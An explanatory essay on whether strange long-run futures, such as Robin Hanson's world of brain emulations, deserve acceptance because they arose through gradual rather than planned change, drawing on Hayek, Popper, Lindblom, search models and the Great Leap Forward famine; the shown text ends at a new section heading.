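# Gradual and planned change as standards for judging the long-run future

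## What does it mean to judge a future by how it came about?

Many people who think about the long-run future, meaning the coming centuries and beyond, judge a possible future by comparing it with present values or plans. Others judge it by how it came about. They think a future can deserve acceptance because it grew out of many small adjustments by people acting separately, and because such adjustments have served humanity better than plans have. This view combines a historical claim with a moral one, and a person can accept either without the other.

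This question is easier to examine through a specific example of a strange future. *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, describes one in unusual detail.

### The world of the ems

An em, short for emulation, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers scan the brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a computer model that processes signals the same way. A good enough model responds to the world much as the original person did, so people can talk to it and give it a job. Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within roughly a century and will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale.

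Most of the consequences follow from copying. In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a firm that fills a thousand programming jobs by finding one excellent worker and copying her a thousand times. Labour becomes so plentiful that wages fall until they barely cover the hardware and energy an em runs on. Competition also selects the workers, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, people who love their work and spend half or more of their waking hours on it. An em with a task to do often splits off a "spur", a copy that works for a few hours and then ends or retires to a far slower speed, and at any one time most ems are spurs.

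Ems live in a few hot, dense cities, mostly in splendid virtual surroundings without hunger or illness, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Their economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans live far away, comfortably retired on their investments, and have little influence. The era may give way to something even stranger after a year or two of calendar time.

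In Hanson's scenario, competition produces such a world without anyone planning it. A firm that employs ems undercuts a firm that does not, and a worker who agrees to short-lived copies gets business that more reluctant workers turn down. Hanson sees the same pattern in the arrival of farming and of industry, when people who took up the new way of life quickly displaced those who kept to the old one. He also expects each era to think its own ways superior, and he attributes changes in attitude more to people adapting to new situations than to moral progress.

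Many readers still recoil from the world Hanson describes. The blogger Socrates (2016), in a review also called *The Age of Em*, called the book the "best worst book" he had read in a long while and its world an efficiency utopia. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the reviewer quotes Hanson's remark that where life is cheap, death can be cheap as well, and responds, "Really?" Alexander grants that his values may be provincial but still wants to defend them.

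### Process and outcome

People who make these complaints are applying an outcome standard, since they judge the em world by what it contains, measured against some set of values. Someone who replies that the em world would arise through trade and competition, with no tyrant imposing it, has switched to a process standard and is judging the future by how it came about.

People rely heavily on outcomes in everyday judgement. In *Choices*, a late chapter of the book, Hanson cites a study in which people evaluated possible societies of 2050. They cared most about how honest, warm and friendly future people would be, and rather little about wealth, disease, crime or scientific progress. Hanson suspects that people think about distant times abstractly, and that abstract thought serves partly to show others that one respects the usual norms. This may explain the answers without showing that they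 are wrong.

Political philosophers have argued over the two standards mainly in connection with property. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that a distribution of wealth is just if people acquired what they have by legitimate means, whatever the final shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the appeal of looking beyond those shares. Three people, A, B and C, might have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or of 4, 22 and 13, or of 20, 8 and 8. An egalitarian picks the first set because it is the most equal, and someone who wants the largest total picks the second. But if B holds A as a slave and employs C as overseer in the second case, and A is fully free only in the third, any sensible judge would want to know that before choosing, and the income figures don't include it.

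A second case from the same entry supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a gang seizes a coercive apparatus that others built through years of murder and plunder, then has a change of heart and uses it only to protect everyone's rights. Most of what matters about that state seems to be how it behaves now, so it may be worth keeping despite its terrible origins.

Hanson's clearest process standard concerns robots. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among future machines to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree asks whether property is safe and goods are cheap, and cares little how the locals answer surveys about their values. He argues that humans should likewise care most that they and the robots share a law both sides can accept, and much less about what the robots want. A reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values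 are?*, objects that machines which wanted humans to get what humans value would in principle be far better than machines that only trade with them.

A legal process standard of this sort tests whether anyone suffered force or theft along the way, while the gradualist's tests whether people could notice and correct mistakes. Hanson's disagreement with his colleague Bryan Caplan, which he recounts in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, shows how the two tests can give different results. Caplan expects that human legal systems would not treat ems as human, so self-interested owners would enslave them. Hanson answers that slavery has been rare in history and is not especially productive today. If Caplan is right, the em world could still emerge from thousands of small competitive steps, each a response to the last, but it would fail any process standard that forbids coercion.

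### Four contrasts inside "gradual versus planned"

Gradual change happens through many small steps by many actors, each of whom can react to the effects of earlier steps. In planned change, an authority coordinates action toward an outcome specified in advance. Each definition combines several features, and a change can have some of them without the others.

A change can take years to prepare and still have to happen in one large step. A country that switches its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, for example, cannot move a few cars at a time.

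The em transition happens quickly, though in small steps. Each decision to run a few more ems is minor and nobody directs the total, yet Hanson, extrapolating from earlier eras, thinks the world economy might go within about five years from present growth rates to doubling every few weeks or months. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a calendar month as about 83 years, so growth would seem slow to it and it would have far more time to react than a human parliament. The em era may therefore count as gradual change for ems and as something closer to an upheaval for everybody else. Proposals for a "long reflection" instead combine slow change with coordination. Humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

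*Many deciders or one.* A single authority can move in small steps and respond to what it finds. A central government might, for example, try a new land law in a few districts, compare the results, and extend the version that worked. Nozick's picture of utopia combines a single framework, which protects everyone's freedom to join and leave communities, with many communities that form, imitate each other and die out. He favors this arrangement because he thinks people know too little to design the best society in advance. He asks readers to picture cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then to explain why their own attempt would be any less laughable.

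Markets need little central planning, but the people and firms in them plan all the time, as the statistician Gelman (2007) points out in *One reason why plans are good*. Hanson expects ems (brain emulations) to plan even more, because one em can plan and train for a job and then split into many copies who carry out the plan. In *How Planning Helps*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people plan too much relative to trying things and responding to the results. He still thinks planning is useful, even for the distant future, because it helps people work out which quantities they need to watch to learn from trial and error.

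A five-year plan could have failed because it was too big or too hurried, because one office decided everything, or because nobody was allowed to report bad news. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only some of these causes are reasons to leave a matter to decentralised adjustment.

### The argument in premises

Set out explicitly, the case for accepting strange futures on the strength of their origins runs as follows.

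1. Gradual, decentralised adjustment has produced better results than plans have.
2. That record carries over to the far future.
3. A future that comes out of a reliable process deserves acceptance.
4. So a future reached by gradual adjustment can be acceptable even if it is very strange to people alive now.

The first premise, the track-record claim, is historical. The premise that the record carries over is a forecast. It draws on history, but it also requires a theory of why gradual change did well and a reason to think the same causes will still operate. The premise about reliable processes and the conclusion, the acceptance claim, are both moral.

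A person can think the past has gone well without accepting the forecast that the future will too. In one reply to Caplan on the economics site Econlib, the writer agrees that things have gone well for humanity so far, but extrapolates the present course to a wave of self-replicating probes that turns every reachable galaxy into something people today would regard as nearly worthless.

The word "better" also puts a moral judgement into the historical premise. The philosopher John Rawls's distinction between pure and imperfect procedural justice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* summarises, helps to locate that judgement. In pure procedural justice, there is no right answer apart from the procedure's result. When a coin toss decides who starts a game, whoever wins it fairly should start. In imperfect procedural justice, a right answer exists independently, and the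 procedure usually but not always reaches it. People trust criminal trials, for example, because they mostly convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

An appeal to track record treats gradual change like a trial, where a result can be right or wrong, rather than like a coin toss to choose between teams. Anyone who says that gradual change has worked well must have some measure of working well, such as longer lives or fewer famines, and so has already judged the past by its outcomes. The process standard then gives a reason to trust results that nobody can yet inspect. This is a reasonable way to argue, and according to the same entry, most philosophers judge procedures largely by the outcomes they tend to produce. But if someone describes the future in detail and it scores badly on the measure that made the record look good, the defender can trust gradual change in general and still doubt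 that result, as a juror can trust trials and doubt a particular verdict.

Calling a process reliable also requires saying what it reliably produces. Competition may reliably produce behaviour that spreads and survives, but Hanson says there is no guarantee that such adaptive behaviour is good for the world as a whole. He does not make the four-step argument in his book, where he mainly tries to foresee what will happen rather than what should happen. When he does ask readers disturbed by the em era to reconsider, he tells them to look at it from the point of view of its typical residents and see what they enjoy and take pride in. This still judges the future by its outcome, but uses the residents' values instead of the reader's.

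### What "accepting" a future can mean

The word "acceptance" covers at least four attitudes, and the debate over ems has examples of most of them.

Accepting a future may mean only expecting it. Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent after allowing for the chance that they fail. We can't infer from these estimates whether he approved of the future he analysed.

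Judging a future by how it came about may also mean declining to use force to prevent it. Hanson argues that ending the influence of evolutionary selection on humanity's descendants would require forceful global control over almost all reproduction, and that partial controls would favour whoever was best at evading them. Someone could find the em world repugnant and still conclude that the police power needed to stop it would be worse.

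To call a future permissible is to say that the people who bring it about do no wrong. In Nozick's theory of property, for example, holdings are just if they arose legitimately, even if the owners are foolish or the result is dreary.

Last, someone may think the future good, or better than the alternatives. In Econlib's *On a 0-10 scale, 0 being hell, 10 being paradise* (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate the present Earth, the Age of Em, and an Age of Em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson first said that he wrote as an expert on facts, not values. He then took the question to be about the value of the entire future, and gave a 2 to humans who continue without any AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage, and 4.9 to the version in which biological humans go extinct a year later. He tied the 5 to the decent chance that civilisation would then continue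 further, so it does not rate em life by itself.

Caplan was appalled, and wrote in Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is an enormous harm if the future as a whole is enormously valuable. Caplan added that he was not even slightly worried about robots wiping out mankind, so the two men's disagreement about how bad this would be did not depend on how likely it was.

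How much a defender of the four-step argument has to prove depends on the attitude they want to justify toward a gradually evolved future. They may be able to show that nobody should use force against it just by showing that the force would be dangerous and the planners ignorant. But to show that the future would be good, they have to show that the process tends to produce what is worth having, and say by whose standards.

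## Why would many small adjustments do better than a plan, and when would they do worse?

Anyone who expects gradual change to keep doing well has to explain why it did well before. One explanation is that no planner can gather the knowledge that people use when they adjust separately. Another is that everyone makes mistakes, and mistakes are easier to find and undo when the steps are small. Mathematical models of search support parts of both explanations, but in some conditions they also show a series of sensible small steps leading to a bad outcome.

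### Knowledge that a planner cannot collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economists had misdescribed the economic problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one person knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, but this knowledge is scattered among many people, in fragments that sometimes contradict each other. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts soon go out of date. Official statistics also leave them out, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision.

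Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". This man knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek thought he could learn most of what he needs from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises and tin users economise without knowing which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those materials, so their users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although only a handful know the cause.

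This argument supports having many people make decisions, but it does not by itself favour small steps. A higher tin price may lead one user to skip an order and another to close a factory. The argument also covers only effects that prices reflect. If the mine poisons a river that nobody owns, the price of tin does not reflect the harm to the fish.

Computers have weakened the argument that planning requires too much calculation. Gwern points out in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that large companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, far beyond what Soviet planners could solve. A planner with faster computers still does not know which steamers are half empty, but a company that tracks every vehicle and sale collects much of that knowledge automatically.

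Gwern also proposes a reason why planning inside firms and competition between them work well together. A firm's managers can plan quickly and in detail, but their plans may rest on a mistake. Bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful test of those plans, because a firm may make a billion decisions before it fails, and the failure doesn't show which ones were to blame. But the test is hard to cheat, so over time it removes firms whose plans no longer match reality. If that is right, plans deserve some of the credit that people give to markets, as long as each plan is one among many and can fail without bringing down the others.

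Edmund Burke, the British politician, argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that any one person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over centuries. He considered governing an experimental science that nobody could learn from first principles, since schemes that begin well often end badly. In his essay *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the philosopher Michael Oakeshott offered a reason why reformers miss so much of this inherited knowledge. He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book, for example, is useful mainly to someone who already knows how to cook. Likewise, a reformer who replaces a court or a school with a written design may preserve its rules but lose the habits that made them work.

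Gwern doubts that old practices contain much knowledge. Natural selection needs things that copy themselves, vary, and survive at different rates. Whole cultures rarely die out, and each contains thousands of practices, so a culture's survival is weak evidence for any one of them. Practices also change quickly as fashions and neighbours change. Gwern contrasts farming with traditional medicine. A farmer sees the harvest every year, depends on it, and can often tell what went wrong, so farming customs tend to be fairly good. A healer's patients mostly recover or die for reasons unrelated to the treatment, and few traditional remedies work apart from simple ones such as setting broken bones. Burke's argument is therefore strong only for practices whose results people could see and act on.

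### Finding and correcting mistakes

*Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reproduces a 1940 lecture in which the philosopher Karl Popper defended small steps in social reform. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who begins with a blueprint of the ideal society and works toward it, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time to reduce them.

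Popper thought people agree more easily about suffering than about perfection, so the piecemeal reformer can rely more on persuasion and less on force. Someone who changes one institution at a time can also see what each change did. If a government rebuilds the courts, the schools and the tax system in the same year and crime rises, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

His most original point is that planners stop learning from complaints. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the authority in charge must learn to ignore or suppress objections. It will then miss the reasonable ones too, and lose its main way of finding out whether the plan is working. The plan also takes so long that its makers may change their minds, or die and be succeeded by people who want a different ideal. The steps already taken may then lead away from the new goal.

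Popper considered the objection that engineers design whole machines and factories in advance. He replied that they can because earlier engineers had made many small trials and mistakes, and that large designs work only within the range of that experience. He thus concedes that a large plan may be sensible when people have already tested its parts, so the case against planning is strongest where a society is doing something new. His argument also leaves open who should take the small steps. The piecemeal engineer could be a minister in a central government, provided that people are free to criticise the minister.

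The political scientist Charles Lindblom used similar ideas to describe how officials work. His paper *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) compares two methods, which University of Utah's *Muddling Through* sets side by side. An official using the "root" method settles on goals, examines every important option, then picks the best means. An official using the "branch" method compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and works out what to value partly by choosing between them. Two officials can agree on a higher pension even if one wants to reduce poverty and the other wants to win an election. ArtsJournal's *strategic planning and muddling through in the arts* (2023) treats the paper as something of an application of Oakeshott's warning about rationalism.

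Lindblom gave four reasons why small steps avoid serious and lasting mistakes (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all*, 2020). Policy-makers learn from earlier steps what similar ones will do. They don't have to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because no step has to settle the matter. Each step tests the predictions behind the previous one, and officials can often correct an error fairly quickly.

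The branch method deliberately leaves out many consequences. Lindblom did not think this was dangerous, because he believed almost every important interest has a "watchdog" somewhere in the political system. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that bargaining among such groups can take fuller account of a society's values than any attempt at complete analysis. That may be true for farmers and trade unions, but people who will live in two hundred years have no lobby, so a method that relies on complaints to find its errors will tend to overlook the errors that harm them.

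In the Overcoming Bias post *How Planning Helps*, Hanson suspects that people plan too much, partly to impress each other or to have an excuse ready. He notes that the law often excuses a firm that had a plan to prevent a harm, even if the plan did not work. But he thinks planning is still useful, because trial and error fails if people watch the wrong things. A baker who changes the flour, the oven temperature and the proving time, but records only the flour, may never find out why some loaves rise. Thinking a plan through can draw attention to the temperature and proving time, and Hanson argues that this helps even when people have no confidence in the plan's predictions.

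In *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, Csaszar and Levinthal (2015) modeled this problem formally. Their managers search for both a good strategy and a good way of picturing the choice, and the picture affects which strategies they find. Hanson, applying his view to the risks of AI, wanted a few people to think early about what to track and most of the effort to wait until concrete things went wrong, which is sound advice only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

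### How large should a step be?

A model from biology gives a way to calculate how small a step should be in one simple kind of search, which none of these writers offered. Ronald Fisher devised it in 1930 to explain why complex organisms evolve through small changes, and *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives its modern form.

An organism with n traits, such as the length of a wing or the thickness of a shell, can be represented as a point in a space with n dimensions. The best possible combination of traits is also a point in that space, at distance d from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

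Let θ be the angle between the step and the direction of the best point. By the law of cosines, the new squared distance is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ. The step therefore helps only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. When n is large, a random direction is almost always close to sideways, and cos θ follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a step helps is therefore

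P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

With 100 traits and a distance of 1, a step of 0.1 helps about 31 per cent of the time and a step of 0.4 about 2 per cent. Having more traits lowers these chances. With 400 traits, the step of 0.1 helps only about 16 per cent of the time.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura saw that this does not favour the smallest possible steps, even though the chance of improvement approaches one half as r shrinks. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may die or fail to breed for reasons unrelated to the mutation. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance that a slightly useful mutation disappears in its first generation at about 37 per cent, in a population of steady size.

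*Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* explains that selection can spread a useful mutation through the whole population once the mutation is reasonably common. But most small improvements never become that common.

If a helpful mutation's chance of surviving grows in proportion to its size, then multiplying a mutation's size by its chance of being helpful gives a rough score for how much mutations of that size contribute.

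| Size of step | Chance that it helps | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 31% | 0.031 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 0.034 |
| 0.40 | 2% | 0.009 |

Medium-sized steps do best, and something similar is true in politics. If a new teaching method raises test scores by a tiny amount, the gain is lost in normal year-to-year variation, and schools have no reason to keep the method.

The major difference between Fisher's model and reform is that mutations occur in random directions. A reformer who knew the exact direction of the best point could take a step of any length up to twice the distance to it and still end up closer, and the ideal step would go all the way there. The model supports small steps for people who don't know the right direction and face many traits at once. Much of the disagreement between gradualists and planners is about how well that description fits a government.

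### What the option to reverse is worth

Small steps have a further advantage if people can reverse them. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland analysed this advantage in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), with countries leaving communism in mind.

Suppose a reform is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. If a government adopts it irrevocably, the expected value is 0. If the government instead runs a trial that loses 1 but reveals the result, and can then drop the reform without further loss, it keeps a gain of 10 half the time and returns to where it began the other half. The expected value is then 5 − 1 = 4. The whole improvement comes from being able to stop.

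The trial's advantage can easily vanish if the numbers change. The trial is worth 0, the same as adopting the reform outright, if going back means a loss of 8, or if going back means no loss but the trial gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time. If the government is 90 per cent sure that the reform is good, outright adoption and a perfect trial are both worth 8, so a government that is more confident than that should adopt the reform without a trial.

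Dewatripont and Roland studied reforms that depend on each other. Freeing prices, for instance, may do little good while state monopolies set them. A country that has carried out only half of such a package may find its situation so uncomfortable that it must either continue or reverse course. They argued that this can favor gradual reform. If the first reform turns out well, people who dislike the next one may accept it to avoid losing what they have gained, so a government can build support by starting with the more popular reform. But delay also has drawbacks, and doing everything at once can be better when an early stage reveals little about the whole package.

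### Searches that stop in the wrong place

Reforms that depend on each other create a more general problem. A workshop with skilled craftsmen and hand tools might earn 6. With an assembly line and workers trained to run it, the workshop would earn 9, but with only one of those two changes it would earn 3. An owner who makes one change at a time, and keeps only the changes that help, will never get past 6. Economists and biologists call such a position a local optimum, meaning that it is better than every option one change away but is not the best option overall.

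Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, modelled organisations whose features interact in this way. Each organisation improved through local changes, and its form at founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which local optimum the organisation found. When the environment changed, organisations with tightly connected parts often failed, and their survival was associated with successful wholesale reorientation. Organisations with loosely connected parts could cope through local adjustment. *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* adds that more interactions mean more local optima, as long as the pattern of interactions stays the same.

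Traps of this kind can appear even when there is only one best point. In the version of Fisher's model that Hwang and colleagues studied, evolution draws on a fixed list of mutations, each of which moves the organism a set distance in a set direction. Two mutations that help separately may overshoot the best point together. Some combinations are therefore fitter than every combination one mutation away, but less fit than the best combination. The number of these traps grows exponentially with the length of the list. Laws and technologies also tend to come in fixed packages, so a society could get stuck even if everyone agreed on where it should go.

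A search can also end too early because the searchers become discouraged. In *Searching for Good Policies*, Callander (2008) models voters who, at each election, choose the policy on a single scale that looks best for the present period. They know the general trend that links policies to outcomes, but actual outcomes depart from it irregularly, and voters learn a policy's outcome only by trying it.

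Suppose voters want an outcome of 0 and currently have 5. Each unit of policy change lowers the outcome by 1 on average, with a variance of 4. Their best move is a jump of 3 units, which they expect to bring the outcome down to 2. They do not aim for 0, because uncertainty grows with the length of the jump. If the outcome instead rises above 7.25, they go back to 5 and never experiment again. They stop even though they are certain that a perfect policy exists, because looking for it now seems too risky.

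In Callander's simulations with these values for trend and variance, between 17 and 50 per cent of runs got stuck in this way, depending on the starting point. Voters who began at 10, the worse starting point, ended up better off on average than voters who began at 5, because they had more reason to keep looking. The voters' impatience makes the problem worse. Each generation bears the risks of its own experiments, but later generations also benefit from the lessons, so people experiment less than they would if they cared about everyone who will learn from the results.

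Poor performers may be especially likely to give up. In a related model with cautious searchers, *The Risk of Failure* (Callander and Matouschek, 2019) finds a trap in which those who are doing badly avoid experiments and so never learn how to do better. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Langendorf and Burgess, 2025) proves that a searcher with limited time should hold out for something better than the average of what is available, unless searching costs so much that it is not worth starting.

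Callander's voters also start with larger steps than Lindblom would have advised. Their early moves are often bold, and become small only after they have found one policy that goes too far and another that does not go far enough. This depends on their knowing the general trend. Malladi (2025), in *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look*, studied a searcher who knows only that similar options have similar quality and who wants a good result even in the worst case. If she thinks ahead, she typically stays closer to her past discoveries than a short-sighted searcher would. Bold steps therefore suit people who have some idea of the direction, as Fisher's model also implies.

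In *A Model of Muddling Through*, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor (1995) tested Lindblom's claims more directly by building a formal model of the branch method. Lindblom had said that it helps to return to the same problem repeatedly and to have several decision-makers work on it. Bendor found that both claims hold if policy areas do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways, but fail under other realistic kinds of conflict. A transport ministry and a housing ministry that keep revising their own policies may keep undoing each other's work. The claim that officials should look only at options close to the present policy fared even worse and was invalid in many plausible settings.

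Small adjustments can do worse than bold changes when an official can judge proposals accurately and reject the bad ones. Suppose cautious proposals are worth +1 or −1, and bold ones +10 or −10, with equal chances. Because the official rejects the bad proposals, the average gain is 0.5 from a cautious proposal and 5 from a bold one. Caution is useful when people cannot tell in advance which bold proposals are bad, or cannot undo the bad ones afterwards.

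In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well, since evidence for the limits of human thought and the importance of conflicting preferences had grown. He also found that the method Lindblom recommended had nearly disappeared as a single strategy, but that its parts were thriving in fields such as computer science, often combined with the kind of optimisation that Lindblom associated with planners.

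Early steps can also make it harder to change course later. Once a country has built thousands of kilometres of railway to one gauge, it has a reason to build every new line to match, even if engineers would now choose another. This is an example of path dependence, in which where a process ends depends on accidents of where it began. *everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of aircraft designers, who often keep to their predecessors' thoroughly tested designs because the margins for error are so tight. These choices are individually prudent, but together they leave most other designs unexplored.

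Political systems with many decision-makers may not move in small steps. If budgets changed through many small independent adjustments, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) found instead that most budgets barely change and a few change by far more than a normal distribution would predict. When many groups can block a change, problems may build up until a large correction becomes unavoidable, and that correction is harder to reverse than a small one.

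### Harms to others and competitive races

The case for gradual change is much weaker when the people making the adjustments don't bear the harm they cause. A factory owner who tries a cheaper process and sees profits rise learns that the process is profitable. If it also gives people downstream a disease, the owner's trial and error will lead toward more disease.

In a competitive race, adjustments that benefit each competitor individually can leave everyone worse off. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a thousand fish farms on one lake, each of which earns $1,000 a month when the water is clean. Waste from one farm lowers the income of every farm by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others fall to $699.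 Other owners notice and switch theirs off too.

Each owner who switches off a filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms $1 each. The owners end up with nothing, even though the changes are small, the actors are many, and everyone can see and react to what happened before. Better information would not save them, because they may already understand where they are heading. Alexander argues more generally that when people compete hard enough for one thing, those who sacrifice other values to get it will displace those who refuse. The em economy works in a similar way when firms prefer workers who agree to short-lived copies.

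An agreement to run the filters would solve the problem if someone enforced it. Hayek later suggested that rules like this can evolve without a designer. He extended his argument from prices to customs, and proposed that groups with useful rules about property, honesty and contracts grew and prospered, while other groups copied them or declined.

The economist Viktor Vanberg criticised this theory in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986). He argued that Hayek had treated two different processes as one: individuals imitating practices that benefit them, and groups with good rules outlasting groups with bad ones. Imitation explains why people keep to one side of the road, because anyone who breaks that rule suffers for it. It does not explain why an owner would run a filter, since each owner does best when everyone else obeys the rule and he does not. A group whose owners all comply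 may prosper, but an owner who starts to cheat would prosper more, so the theory needs an account of what stops cheating from spreading. Vanberg also observed that markets serve people well only under suitable rules, such as those against force and fraud. It would be odd if competition among rules needed no such conditions.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gives part of an answer in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She collected cases in which people who shared a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system had made their own rules and kept them for decades or centuries. Around 1970, fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting over the best places to set their nets. Their cooperative spent more than ten years working out a solution by trial and error. Each September the fishers draw lots for named sites, and every day each boat moves to the next site, so everyone gets a turn at the best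 ones. Cheating is hard because the fisher whose turn it is will be there to object.

So people can escape a race without a central planner, and can find the way out gradually. Ostrom also recorded failures. In the successful cases, it was clear who belonged to the group, members could help change the rules, they watched each other, and penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders. Alexander doubted that such local remedies could end these races in general, and put his hope in a superintelligent AI with human values that would be powerful enough to coordinate everyone. That would be central control on the largest possible scale, with the problem of suppressed complaints that worried Popper. Ostrom's fishers avoided that problem, but they numbered about a hundred and could see each other's boats. Nobody has shown that their method works among billions of strangers, or on behalf of people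 who are not yet born.

### When gradual search can be trusted

Compare two things that change through many separate decisions: the food in a city's restaurants and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

A cook who tries a new dish knows by the end of the week whether customers like it. If they don't, the restaurant bears most of the cost and can take the dish off the menu the next day. Other restaurants try different dishes and copy the ones that sell. A rival who serves something worse gains little if customers can taste the difference, and hygiene rules deal with much of the harm that customers cannot detect. Nobody needs a plan for the city's food, and a plan would probably make it worse.

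Emissions are different in almost every respect. The effects of a tonne of carbon dioxide take decades to appear in full, and no one can trace them to a particular car or power station. Most of the harm falls on other people, many of them not yet born. A firm that cuts its emissions at its own expense may lose business to one that does not. There is only one atmosphere, so nobody can try several versions and compare, and removing the gas later costs far more than emitting it. Millions of people could make small adjustments for a century without correcting the error, unless governments or agreements changed their incentives.

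People can trust gradual search most when results come back quickly and clearly, when the people harmed by a decision either made it themselves or can make themselves heard, and when changes are easy to reverse. It also helps if several groups start from different places and can copy each other, since a single group may be stuck at a local optimum without knowing it. If small steps toward a better option would first make things worse, someone has to be able to take a larger step. Nobody should have to choose between joining in a harmful practice and being driven out by those who do.

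The em world satisfies some of these conditions better than others. Ems would have plenty of time to notice the effects of their changes, and firms would try many arrangements, but competition would punish any firm that turned down a profitable arrangement because it was unpleasant. Biological humans could complain but not change anything. An early city could switch off its first few ems fairly easily, but a civilisation that depended on their labour could not.

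## How have large plans for society turned out?

The best-known evidence against planned change comes from a handful of twentieth-century catastrophes. Researchers have reconstructed some of them in enough detail to explain what went wrong. But these cases are famous because they were terrible, so they can't show how often plans fail. Estimating that rate requires large collections of ordinary plans, which researchers have assembled for public works, communes, constitutions and social programmes.

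### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country and transform its farming within a few years. It put peasants into large communes with shared kitchens and moved many of them from the fields to other work such as steelmaking. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

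The three economists found that the countryside had enough food to prevent mass starvation. The 1959 harvest was about 15 per cent smaller per person than the one before. After the state had taken its share, rural areas still held grain worth about 2,300 calories per person per day. The economists estimated that people needed about 800 calories a day to survive, and about 1,900 to do heavy labour or grow up healthy. So some places must have had far less than others. Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, which was not true in normal years.

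Meng and colleagues trace this pattern to the way the state collected grain. Each year the central government set every region's grain quota in advance by estimating the coming harvest from past ones and subtracting what the peasants needed. Verified harvest figures took more than a year to reach Beijing, so the estimates usually relied on harvests from at least two years earlier. The quota stayed the same even if the crop fell short of the estimate.

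In one example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food a year. Both regions lose a fifth of their crop in one year out of five. The planners want everyone to eat equally well on average, so every year they send the city 106 tons of grain from region A and 29 from region B.

| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
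| Left to eat | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons and needs only 300, yet the quotas leave people in the most fertile region hungry. The same quotas do no harm in normal years. Chinese harvests rose almost every year from 1949 to 1957, so the system's record just before the famine gave little warning of the harm it would do when harvests fell.

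Meng and colleagues compared provinces between 1954 and 1964 and estimated that the quota system explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They call the calculation crude. By their estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes, such as the Great Leap's own policies and the zeal of provincial leaders.

The government used fixed quotas because local officials, who knew their harvests better than Beijing did, often lied about them, either to keep grain back or to win promotion. A quota that ignored their latest reports gave them less reason to lie, but it also ignored the honest reports. In 1957 and 1958 a political purge removed many able officials, including statisticians. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, other leaders did not believe him. The government made no systematic response until the summer of 1960, when a large share of the victims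 were already dead. Popper had warned that planners would learn to ignore complaints, and the Chinese leaders who did so also controlled all the food.

### Villages in Tanzania

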